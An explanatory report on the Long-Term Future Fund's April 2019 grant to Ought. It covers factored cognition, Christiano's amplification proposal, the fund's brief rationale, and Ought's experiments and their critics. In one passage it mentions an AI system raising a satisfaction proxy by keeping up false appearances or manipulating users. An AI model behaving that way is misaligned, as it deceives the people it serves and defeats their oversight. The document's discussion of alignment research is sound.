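# The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grant to Ought and its rationale

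## Ought, factored cognition and the fund in early 2019

Ought was a small nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. It studied whether people, and eventually machines, could answer hard questions by splitting the thinking into many small pieces and giving each to someone who sees little of the whole. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recommended a $50,000 grant to Ought. The LTFF is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects.

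Matt Wage, a member of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the grant in the fund's April 2019 payout report, which publicly lists the round's grants and the reasons for each. His entry on Ought is two short paragraphs and doesn't mention any experiment or factored cognition, Ought's name for its subject. The fund therefore left no assessment of Ought's research to evaluate, so a reader who wants to judge the grant has to start with what Ought was doing and why its backers thought it mattered.

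### Ought at the turn of the year

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Ought's team page from about this time lists only two other staff: Derek Elkins, a research engineer, and Ben Rachbach, the interim head of operations. Two contractors built software and ran tests. Ought was trying to grow, but hiring was slow. According to its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), it had considered about 70 candidates before hiring Elkins in November. It had also considered about 60 for chief operating officer but had not yet filled the position. It also wanted to hire a web engineer, a researcher and someone whose main job would be to run experiments.

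Ought's stated mission was to work out how machine learning could support tasks that require thinking and reflection. Stuhlmüller's team looked for methods that would become more useful as machine learning improved, without needing ever more data from people. At the end of 2018, Ought admitted that it had not made clear how much it was a research lab and how much it was aiming to make a product.

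In its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought described itself as "primarily talent-constrained" and said it was not actively seeking donations. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had recommended $525,000 for general support and expected this, together with a separate grant from Paul Christiano, to last one to three years. During the second half of 2018, Ought also received $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, and $10,000 from the LTFF.

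Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, had devised the alignment proposal that Ought's work was meant to inform. He also sat on Ought's board and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. One of the four reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the grant was that Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and that it trusted his judgement. The early support for Ought rested a good deal on one person's view of his own research programme, though he may well have been the best-placed person to judge it.

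### How factored cognition works

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer many questions that need a little research, but not one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if you had never studied physics. You could do much more if you could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also had 15 minutes of subjective time and replied immediately. If every copy had 100 copies of its own, the tree would contain 10,100 helpers and provide roughly 2,500 hours of thought, although nobody in it would have worked for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree could do and which, if any, it could not.

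When real people take the place of copies, each worker opens a workspace that contains one question. The worker can answer it or write subquestions, which go to other workers in separate workspaces. Each worker sees only the information included in the question and in the answers to their subquestions.

Suppose a town wants to know whether it would be cheaper over the next ten years to keep its old bus or buy a new one. It has a thick file on each bus.

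1. The first worker sees the question and links to the two files, with no time to read either. She writes two subquestions: what will the old bus cost to run for ten years, and what will the new one cost to buy and run for ten years?
2. A second worker sees only the subquestion about the old bus, with a link to its file. He asks what that bus cost to run last year.
3. A third worker sees only that request and the link. She finds the right page of the accounts and answers $14,000.
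4. The second worker's workspace opens again with this figure in it. He multiplies by ten and sends up $140,000.
5. A fourth worker sees only the subquestion about the new bus. He adds a price of $90,000 to ten years of running costs at $6,000 a year and sends up $150,000.
6. The top workspace opens again with both totals, and the worker there answers that the town should keep the old bus and save about $10,000.

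No one has read both files, and the people who looked up the figures don't need to know that a town is choosing between two buses.

The answer may also be wrong, because old buses tend to get more expensive to run. If this one's costs rise by $1,000 a year, they will total $195,000 over the next ten years, and the new bus is clearly the better choice. The third worker had the accounts open and might have noticed the trend, but nobody had asked her about it. The second worker should have asked, but had not seen the accounts. Splitting a problem can separate the person who has a fact from the person who would know that it matters. Whoever writes the subquestions has to anticipate this, and for a harder subject than buses, that may require a real understanding of the whole problem.

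The split does make the mistake easy to find. A stranger who knows nothing about the town can look at the single step "last year cost $14,000, so ten years will cost $140,000" and object that it assumes flat costs. Factored evaluation builds on this by splitting an existing answer or argument into steps and having different people check different steps. Ought lists a presentation from June 2019, after the grant, as the one that demonstrated its factored evaluation experiments. The work on record when the fund made its decision was mostly about producing answers.

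Mosaic was the web app in which Ought's participants built such trees of questions. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber wrote the first version. It had pointers, which are links that let a short question refer to a long text that the worker opens only where needed. It could not yet divide work among several users, so by July 2018 Ought had run only informal tests with one user at a time. A single user who writes and answers every subquestion remembers the whole problem, so such tests give little evidence of whether isolated workers could manage.

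Over the following months a contractor, Zak Miller, added the features needed for a proper test. A scheduler kept two people out of the same workspace and ensured that subquestions were resolved before the questions above them. Each workspace got a time budget, part of which the worker could pass down to a subquestion. Miller also limited the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace, which forced people to split the work without making them rush. Some users could act as "oracles", with full background information and no time budget, and directly answer subquestions that everyone already expected decomposition to handle. This left more time for the subquestions where success was less certain, but a tree with oracles in it no longer shows people with little context solving the whole problem.

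Ought also used two other tools. In Relay, participants took turns working on one shared document instead of a tree, typically for ten minutes each, and left notes for the next person. Affable, a command-line prototype, stored people's actions and reused them when the same situation came up again, which was a small first step towards automation.

### Why it was supposed to matter for AI alignment

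AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Part of the difficulty is that a system learns from a signal of how well it is doing, and for some tasks that signal is hard to provide. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a photograph is labelled correctly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) concerns tasks for which neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough to judge the system's performance on these tasks, and feedback that takes years to arrive is too slow to learn from.

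The usual workaround is to train on something measurable that correlates with what we want. This can go badly when the system is good at raising that measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which a system could raise by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users.

Christiano's alternative, amplification, trains an AI system on the answers of a person who has many copies of that system as assistants, and then repeats the step. In the notation of the 2018 paper, H is the human, X is the AI system, and Amplifyᴴ(X) is the two working together. Given a question Q, the human writes a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. They repeat this for a fixed number of subquestions, and the human then writes the final answer A. X learns to predict A directly from Q. At the start, X answers at random and the human ignores it, so X first learns the easy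 answers that a person can give alone. Those answers then help the human answer slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and so on. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how the human asks subquestions and combines the answers.

If all goes well, X approximates what an enormous tree of people would have said, without anyone having to run the tree. It also picks up people's values, because they decide which considerations to ask about and how to weigh the replies. The paper's longest example compares two designs for a public transit system. The comparison breaks down into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and each of these breaks down further, until someone is estimating maintenance costs or waiting times.

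All of this depends on the human being able to coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that the improvement can be small, since ten copies that together perform 10% better than one would already give X something to learn from. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. That comparison is weaker for factored cognition, because people in firms and laboratories have spent years learning their subject and talk to each other all day, and Ought's set-up deliberately removes both advantages. This is why the supersymmetry question is hard. If no worker has time to learn the physics, the understanding has to exist in the tree as a whole, and it is not obvious that it can.

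The 2018 paper could not settle this. Its experiments trained X on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and X learned them almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems instead of a human, and the paper states that its results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

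Ought set out to fill that gap. Its hypothesis was that hard judgements can be broken into small ones that people with little context can make and check. Mosaic and Relay had no automation, so human participants did every step and the software recorded their work. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected, and few other groups were in a position to test it with people.

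Success in Ought's experiments would have settled less than failure. If people could not solve hard problems in pieces even with plenty of time, amplification would lose the assumption it depends on, at least in the form with small, isolated workers. If they could, someone would still have to show that a machine can learn from the tree without going wrong. In the scheme as Christiano and colleagues describe it, the trained system does not keep the tree's structure and may reach its answers in a quite different way, so people who could check each step during training might not be able to check the finished system's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a broader objection that experiments with human volunteers could not have answered. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argued that Christiano's replies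 to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and said he could see no concrete version in which every part worked at once.

At the end of 2018, the factored cognition hypothesis was still open. Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of tests with several users, which it described as exploratory and meant to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions. It expected its tests to remain exploratory for at least a few more months, including the period when the LTFF was deciding on its grant.

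### The Long-Term Future Fund

A small team ran the fund. *November 2018* (2018), the grant report for the previous round, lists five authors: Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka. Habryka wrote most of the April 2019 report, and Toner, Wage and Zhu also wrote up grants in it. The members were volunteers with other jobs, and the length of each write-up depended heavily on how much time its writer had.

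Applications were open for about a month, then reopened for two more weeks after the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The fund's members chose the grants through independent voting and discussion. The Long-Term Future Fund's report lists 21 final recipients and a total of $875,150, most of it for individuals with their own projects. Ought was one of three established organisations to receive unrestricted money, along with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

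The members formally made recommendations, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, had to approve before any money moved. CEA turned down one grant to an individual because the request did not meet the legal requirements, and later declined a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. CEA checked grants against the law and the fund's remit, so the five members and the people they trusted had to judge whether factored cognition was a promising line of research.

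## What the fund wrote about the grant, and what it left out

The fund members' assessment of Ought appears under the heading "Writeups by Matt Wage" on the Long-Term Future Fund's site. Wage wrote two new sentences, saying that the fund had supported Ought in the previous round for largely the same reasons and that it now also wanted to help Ought find a wider range of donors. He then pasted in the fund's four-sentence note from November 2018, which had accompanied the earlier grant of $10,000.

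The old and new sentences contain five claims:

1. Ought's approach is "interesting and worth trying". Wage offers no evidence for this. He describes the approach only as an attempt to "implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications", which would fit a good many organisations.
2. Ought has a strong team. Wage names nobody on it and cites no past work or referee.
3. Ought is short of suitable people to hire more than it is short of money. Wage calls this the fund's "understanding", without saying where it came from, and gives it as the reason for making only a small grant.
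4. The grant will show what type of organisation the fund is likely to support in future. This is an aim and not a fact about Ought, so the place to look for evidence is the fund's later grants.
5. Ought gets almost all its money from two sources and is trying to change that. This is the only claim that Wage added in April. He names neither source and gives no amounts.

None of the five points is about a result, although at the end of December Ought had published an account of its first tests with several users.

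Wage wrote that the reasoning for the April grant was largely the same as in November, so the rationale depends mostly on a judgement the fund made in a hurry. The fund wanted to finish the November round before the giving season at the end of the year, so it ran what *November 2018* calls "a very short application process". It had about $120,000 to give and left some of it unspent because its members had no time to evaluate many applications that looked promising. They may still have judged Ought carefully, since it was among the few applicants they funded.

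### Checking the claims about hiring and donors

Ought's own updates support the claim about hiring. By July 2018 Ought had considered 117 potential hires without filling any of its advertised roles full-time. It said this was mainly because it had had little time to recruit until recently, and it had also set a high bar. By December it had invited four candidates for chief operating officer to the office and was considering a narrower operations role instead. Ben West, who had led two of its searches, had left for a job at CEA. In a later update, after a chief operating officer and a machine learning engineer had joined, Ought was still recruiting and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

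The fund was right, but this is a reason to give less. More money can't do much for an organisation that can already pay a new employee but can't find one. Larger reserves might make a job offer more attractive by showing the candidate that the job will last, but Wage doesn't argue this.

The claim about donors is harder to check. Besides Open Philanthropy's $525,000, Ought had announced $235,000 from the Future of Life Institute and the LTFF before April 2019. Christiano had also given an amount that neither he nor Ought seems to have published. If the two sources were Open Philanthropy and Christiano, and "almost all" means at least 90%, Christiano would have had to give about $1.6 million, three times as much as Open Philanthropy. He could have given much less if the fund was counting only money already received, since part of the Future of Life Institute's grant was still to come. The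 fund's members may also have seen figures that Ought kept private.

Ought's next big fundraising round fits the claim better. In February 2020, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations, including $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $150,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000, and smaller donors gave the rest. Ten months after the LTFF tried to help Ought diversify, Open Philanthropy and Christiano still supplied 92% of the total. The LTFF's grant could hardly have changed this by itself, as it was less than a tenth the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant.

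Wage could have made a better case for diversification. Open Philanthropy had relied partly on Christiano's judgement, so Ought's two main supporters were not independent. If Christiano had lost faith in the work, Ought might have lost both. A third funder with its own view of factored cognition could have been worth more to Ought than its share of the budget suggests. But this applies to the LTFF only if its members judged the work independently, and Wage doesn't show how they reached their view.

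### Why $50,000?

The fund's members recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and Ought's was 5.4% of that total. Two grants then dropped out. CEA refused one, and a private donor paid for the other before CEA had decided on it. The donor-funded grant was $28,000 to give copies of the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of mathematics competitions. Ought's grant was 5.7% of the remaining $875,150.

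In November, Ought's $10,000 was 10.5% of a much smaller round. By April its grant had grown fivefold but its share of the round had fallen by almost half, which may be why the phrase "only making a small grant" was kept when the text was copied. The fund also supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in both rounds, with $40,000 in November and $50,000 in April. Ought's grant therefore rose from a quarter of MIRI's to the same amount, and the fund having more money does not explain this change. Of the reasons Wage gives, only the wish to diversify Ought's donors was new.

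How the members chose the grants doesn't settle the matter either. They began by scoring almost 100 applications. Habryka later explained, in the online discussion of the report, that this had favoured grants that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was strongly excited about. In the second half of the month-long review, each member instead proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed a grant. Each also proposed how to spend 45% of the budget, and the fund added grants from these second lists until the money ran out. The new method barely changed the result, adding one grant and removing another.

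The fund has not published which list Ought came from. If it was on Wage's 15% list, the grant needed one enthusiast and no veto, whereas on the 45% lists the members would have weighed it against more of the other candidates. If the budget was close to the total recommended, 15% of it was about $138,000. The four grants that Wage wrote up add up to $166,250, so his 15% could not have covered all of them, but Ought's could still have been among those it covered.

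### What readers asked

The report drew more than 180 comments, and some readers noticed that the reasons did not match the amount. One asked why a token grant to an organisation with enough money should be $50,000 rather than $15,000 or $20,000, and another asked a similar question. Habryka answered that he had been less involved in Ought's grant than in almost any other, and that the reader would want Wage's thoughts. When the reader asked whether Wage was following the discussion, Habryka said Wage would probably read it but might not have time to respond. No reply from Wage appears in the thread.

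The question was fair because the money had other uses. The $35,000 between the two figures would have paid for one more of the fund's grants to individuals, several of whom received $30,000. Habryka told another reader that every round had many unfunded applications about as good as the weakest ones it funded. A reader commenting on *November 2018* had argued that hiring held back established groups much more than money did, while small and untested projects did lack money. A member of the fund replied that he basically agreed. On that view, the last $35,000 would probably have done more good elsewhere, unless the members put a high value on giving Ought another donor.

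The reader who had asked about the amount also wondered why the fund was supporting both Ought and Ozzie Gooen, who had developed the first version of Mosaic and received $70,000 for forecasting software. Habryka again said little about Ought. He thought both grants were likely worth making, given Wage's interest in the Ought grant, and he expected the two projects to coordinate. Gooen answered more fully. He said both projects broke down reasoning, but Mosaic split problems into tiny pieces of text, while his software asked people for the probabilities of future events. He thought essentially nobody who saw the two would consider them equivalent. His answer addresses the worry about duplication but adds nothing about why the fund chose Ought.

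Another commenter judged that individual donors and large grantmakers would have missed 20 grants, worth $673,150, out of the 23 recommended. The exceptions were the grants to Ought, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which the commenter considered the kind of organisation that Open Philanthropy tends to support. Open Philanthropy had already supported Ought. This overlap is only a limited objection to the grant, because the point of diversifying Ought's funding was for someone other than Open Philanthropy to pay.

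### What longer entries told the reader

Habryka's own entries show what the fund could have published about Ought. He wrote in the report that he wanted to explain his real reasons for each grant and his biggest hesitations. In his entry on Alex Turner, a doctoral student who received $30,000, he admired how Turner had taught himself mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new ideas. Turner was working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than it needs to. Habryka thought that work on these measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems of alignment.

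Habryka told readers to take the grant to Turner as an endorsement of how he worked, not of what he was working on. He added that he would probably not have recommended it, or at least not for so much money, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. A reader who disagrees with that grant can see which judgments to dispute. The Ought write-up gives the approach and the team half a sentence each, and it isn't clear whether the fund's members would have backed the same team with a different plan, or the same plan with a different team.

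The grant to MIRI is even closer to Ought's case, since both organisations received $50,000 with no conditions. In his entry on MIRI, Habryka praised it highly but said he had not recommended a large grant and was confused about how much good extra money would do there. Ought had said publicly that money was not its main problem, but Wage did not discuss how much good extra money would do at Ought.

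In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka credits Ben Pace, a colleague at the website LessWrong, with helping to write his long entries in both rounds. It would be unfair to compare Wage's entries with Habryka's without mentioning this help. Wage's entries were all brief, but he supported two of his other three grants by saying that people the fund trusted had recommended the applicant or thought well of him. Alex Zhu, whose entries were also fairly short, said that MIRI researchers would assess the work of each of his three grantees. For Ought, Wage cites no referee and names nobody who would assess its later work.

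### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* makes a reasoned case for Ought in just four bullet points. Open Philanthropy thought that the research was important, trusted Christiano, and thought that Ought's plan was flexible and that Stuhlmüller was ready to change it if problems appeared. It had also seen "some minor indications" that Ought was well run: Ought had a connection with Noah Goodman, a researcher at Stanford, and a place in StartX, a programme there for new companies, and Stuhlmüller had already built and tested some prototypes and given public talks. This evidence isn't strong, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged by calling it "minor", but an outsider can check it.

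Open Philanthropy also said in advance how it would follow up. Daniel Dewey, who had investigated the grant, would phone Stuhlmüller once a year and look at whatever Ought had published. He would ask about hiring, research, software and testing, whether other researchers were building on the work, and whether plans had changed. If Ought later wanted to hire more people or extend its funding, Dewey expected to strongly favour renewal, provided that the research impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy considered other measures of success less important. The plan's weakness is that Christiano was one of those advisers, and Open Philanthropy didn't say whose opinion would count.

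The explanations got shorter as the grants to Ought got bigger. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years, and its published reason was a single sentence saying that Ought's research was relevant to AI alignment. In January 2020 it recommended another $1,593,333. It said that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has its own record of the grant. *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the amount as $1,333,333. The $260,000 difference matches the amount that Ought credited to a partnership with Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo.

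Open Philanthropy had paid staff and gave Ought more than $3.1 million over these three grants, but it did not publish answers to its 2018 questions with either renewal. By that standard, Wage's two sentences were not unusual for a repeat grant. But Open Philanthropy had published an argument for supporting Ought with its first grant, while the LTFF had published only the four sentences from November with its own.

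### What happened afterwards

A reader asked Habryka whether the fund planned to check how its grants had turned out. He replied that its members had too little time for regular follow-up. For the time being, he expected to look at results when grantees reapplied, which he thought many would do.

The Long-Term Future Fund had already given Ought $10,000 in November, so its April report would have been a natural place to review what Ought had done since, with that money or otherwise. Wage wrote nothing about this. In the same report, Habryka did review the fund's November grant to Orpheus Lummis for an AI safety event, writing that the event had brought positive testimonials and that he was happy with the grant.

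Ought is not among the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) 13 grantees in August 2019, or among the applicants the fund named as recommended but not ultimately funded. It is also not among the 15 grantees that Habryka (2019) listed in November. The fund did reconsider returning applicants in the November round. Tegan McCaslin, a researcher on AI forecasting, had sent new drafts, and Habryka had contacted more past participants of the AI Safety Camp, a training programme. Ought may not have applied, since it received $1,000,000 from Open Philanthropy that November. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists grants to Ought, only two of which match LTFF grants, those of November 2018 and April 2019. The list omits some Open Philanthropy grants, so it can't rule out a later LTFF grant.

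These two rounds also give some idea of whether Ought was an example of what the fund would support. Most of the money went to individuals. Roam Research, which made note-taking software that many researchers used, was perhaps the grantee most like Ought, and it received $10,000 and then $20,000. Habryka pointed out in August that he could mostly only choose among the people who applied. If the fund hoped its grants to Ought would attract similar organisations, there is little sign of them in these rounds.

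The nearest thing to an outside check is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which Nuño Sempere published in 2021, two years after the grant. He reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds using brief searches of the web and the movement's forums, aiming for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. Of the 23 grants he rated, six had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, three had fallen short of what he thought the fund had hoped for, and three had failed. He found very little information on the other six, and was careful about judging them because some grantees turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

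Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He shared his individual ratings with some of the fund's members but published only two, for a maker of videos about AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. He worried that a harsh or mistaken verdict could hurt the people concerned. Ought's grants may be among the successes, the failures or the five he didn't rate.

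## What Ought's experiments found

By April 2019, Ought had described its experiments in two progress updates on its website. The tests were small, and Ought hesitated to conclude much from them. It published its most careful experiment in January 2020, nine months after the grant.

### Results available in April 2019

The tests closest to Ought's central idea used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions in Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Six sessions used SAT questions, and participants generally had 90 seconds in each workspace. They solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought attributed to lack of time. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split it up.

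Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and a bit more practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Even a perfect score would have had limited value. Amplification requires a tree to do better than its individual members, and most of the participants could presumably have answered an SAT question alone. The sessions mainly gave a rough idea of how much isolation hurts performance on easy questions. In July 2018 Ought had planned a more useful comparison, between isolated workers and one person who writes the whole tree. A human manager would have handed out the tasks, but this was harder than Ought expected, so it built the automatic scheduler instead. The December update doesn't report the comparison.

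In Relay, a looser test, programmers took ten-minute turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both insight and working code. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Between September and November 2018, about 100 people made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four.

Given how much time each problem got, this isn't a clear failure. The attempts add up to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a later account by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, estimates that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes of work. Some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

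Players solved one problem, Prize Strings, in three turns, each quickly building on the last. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem and made substantial progress, but nobody found a bug in one line of code during their ten-minute turn. One participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a clear next step. On a problem about primes, for example, this participant could write a fast test for prime numbers without understanding the rest.

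That last case is what factored cognition is supposed to look like, but Relay's rules did not require it. Every player could see the original problem and everyone's notes, so the experiment limited players' time but not their information. Goldhaber, who ran it, said afterwards that it hadn't been particularly informative. He couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

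The two updates also covered work without teams. Derek Elkins used Affable to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Once a person had worked through two small examples, the software could evaluate every other expression by reusing the recorded steps. A limited amount of human work can therefore, in principle, automate any computation. But the lambda calculus has exact rules, whereas the hard part of answering an open-ended question is working out which steps to take.

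An earlier machine-learning project had gone badly. Ought and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked people to judge several times how likely various statements were to be true, with longer to think each time. They wanted to predict the slow judgements mostly from the fast ones, but the data were poorly suited to this. Two of the researchers made the predictions by hand and did about as well as simple models. Ought publicly acknowledged that the project had taken a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for relatively little scientific gain.

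### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, just before the fund announced its grants, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and switched to factored evaluation. It explained the change in October, so someone who read its website in April would have read about a kind of experiment Ought had already dropped. The fund's members may have known about the switch privately.

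Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is also little point in rebuilding them from small pieces. Factored evaluation also suits machine learning better, because a tree that compares two answers gives a system a signal of which is better, while a tree that produces answers gives it only examples to imitate.

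The new experiments used a game about music reviews from the website Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, which is never enough for the whole review. Two experts who had read it, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, offered different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge had to choose between two experts' answers to it. Experts could not invent quotations or lie about where in the review a quotation came from, but they could mislead the judge in other ways.

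This was a much bigger effort than the SAT sessions, with more than 60 participants working a combined 150-plus hours a week. But Ought said in October that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably, and it gave no figure for how often judges picked the honest answer. Trees still grew too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which shortens a game but leaves most of the tree unchecked.

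Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Instead, many participants found tactics that suited the game's rules and the Pitchfork reviews but seemed unlikely to work elsewhere. Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them one layer at a time. The change was sensible, but it meant that seven months of factored evaluation had produced lessons about how to run the experiment and little evidence about the hypothesis.

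Ought also made a first attempt to replace the human workers with a language model. It trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to break questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" into smaller ones. The system then searched Google for the smaller questions and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard collection. On questions that call for a numerical estimate, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. The figures are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-2 was much less capable than current models.

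### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) published its fullest results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold.

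At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates into one number and compared it with a threshold. If any step fell below the threshold, the method rejected the whole claim. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. Among the settings under which at least 80% of accepted claims were true, it picked those that accepted the most true claims.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
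|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the longest arguments, the method accepted only one false claim but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Calling every claim false would have been correct 51% of the time. The 69% accuracy is based on 49 arguments, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and the uncertainty is greater still because Ought picked the settings after seeing the data. Under another reasonable setting, accuracy with the same arguments falls below 60%.

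Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. Still, they gave at least one step a very low rating in nine of the arguments for false claims and in only one argument for a true claim. Ought concluded that factored evaluation can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, which seems right.

The most important comparison for factored cognition is between the last two rows of the table. An argument made up of only a claim and quotations has one step, so each judge sees all of it. Only arguments with subclaims are split up. Accuracy was 65% without subclaims and 69% with them, but Ought said its results didn't show whether this difference was significant. Some judges of the longer arguments also had more text to read. The hypothesis requires accuracy to keep rising as arguments get deeper, and the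 experiment found no clear sign of this. It also didn't include judges who saw a whole long argument at once, so it can't show how much splitting reduced accuracy.

Ought's study of the errors is perhaps the most useful part. Under the setting used for this study, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Each looked relevant, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

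This is much the same problem as in the town bus example, where the worker with the accounts didn't know that rising costs mattered. To fix it, Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own and using simpler steps in larger trees, but it had not tested either change. Ought also listed weaknesses in the design. Its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgements from people who said it had affected them.

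The write-up discussed future work on arguments five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. But Ought had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the write-up appeared. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in online debates about alignment, later commented on Evans's (2020) announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, to ask whether it was the final update. Dai didn't find the results very conclusive and wanted to know what they implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition.

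### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the answer had been obvious all along, because people are bad at splitting up intellectual work and anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows it. He wrote that most people in bureaucracies are trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is scarce and it is hard to specify what one part of a project needs from another. In his example, a business owner wants a contract and a lawyer can write one. Both mean well, but an owner who also knew contract law would usually end up with a better contract. If alignment is to rely on factoring, nearly every important problem has to be factorable, and a single subproblem that isn't could make the whole scheme fail.

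Wentworth used the relay experiment as evidence. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth said this basically matched the official account. It does match the messy documents and the low number of solutions, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe players who built on each other's work, and they did not think the experiment settled whether the method was inefficient. Relay is the only one of Ought's experiments that Wentworth described, and it least resembles a tree of isolated workers. His case depends mainly on what he has seen of companies.

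Wentworth warned readers that the post was a deliberately uncharitable rant and not his considered view. He also recalled asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the plan was if Ought's experiments failed. As Wentworth remembered it, Christiano said the plan was to go back to more foundational research, and Wentworth thought Christiano had since more or less done so.

Dai, though sceptical of such schemes himself, replied that Wentworth was too confident. He argued that economists attribute many failures of firms and markets to people wanting different things, a problem that a tree made of copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter supported him by describing a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but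 spent hours every week negotiating rules. They had struggled to find out how much an activity benefited one person and harmed the others. Eventually they let everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. Dai granted that this was a difficulty but thought it might matter less in a tree with practically unlimited free labour.

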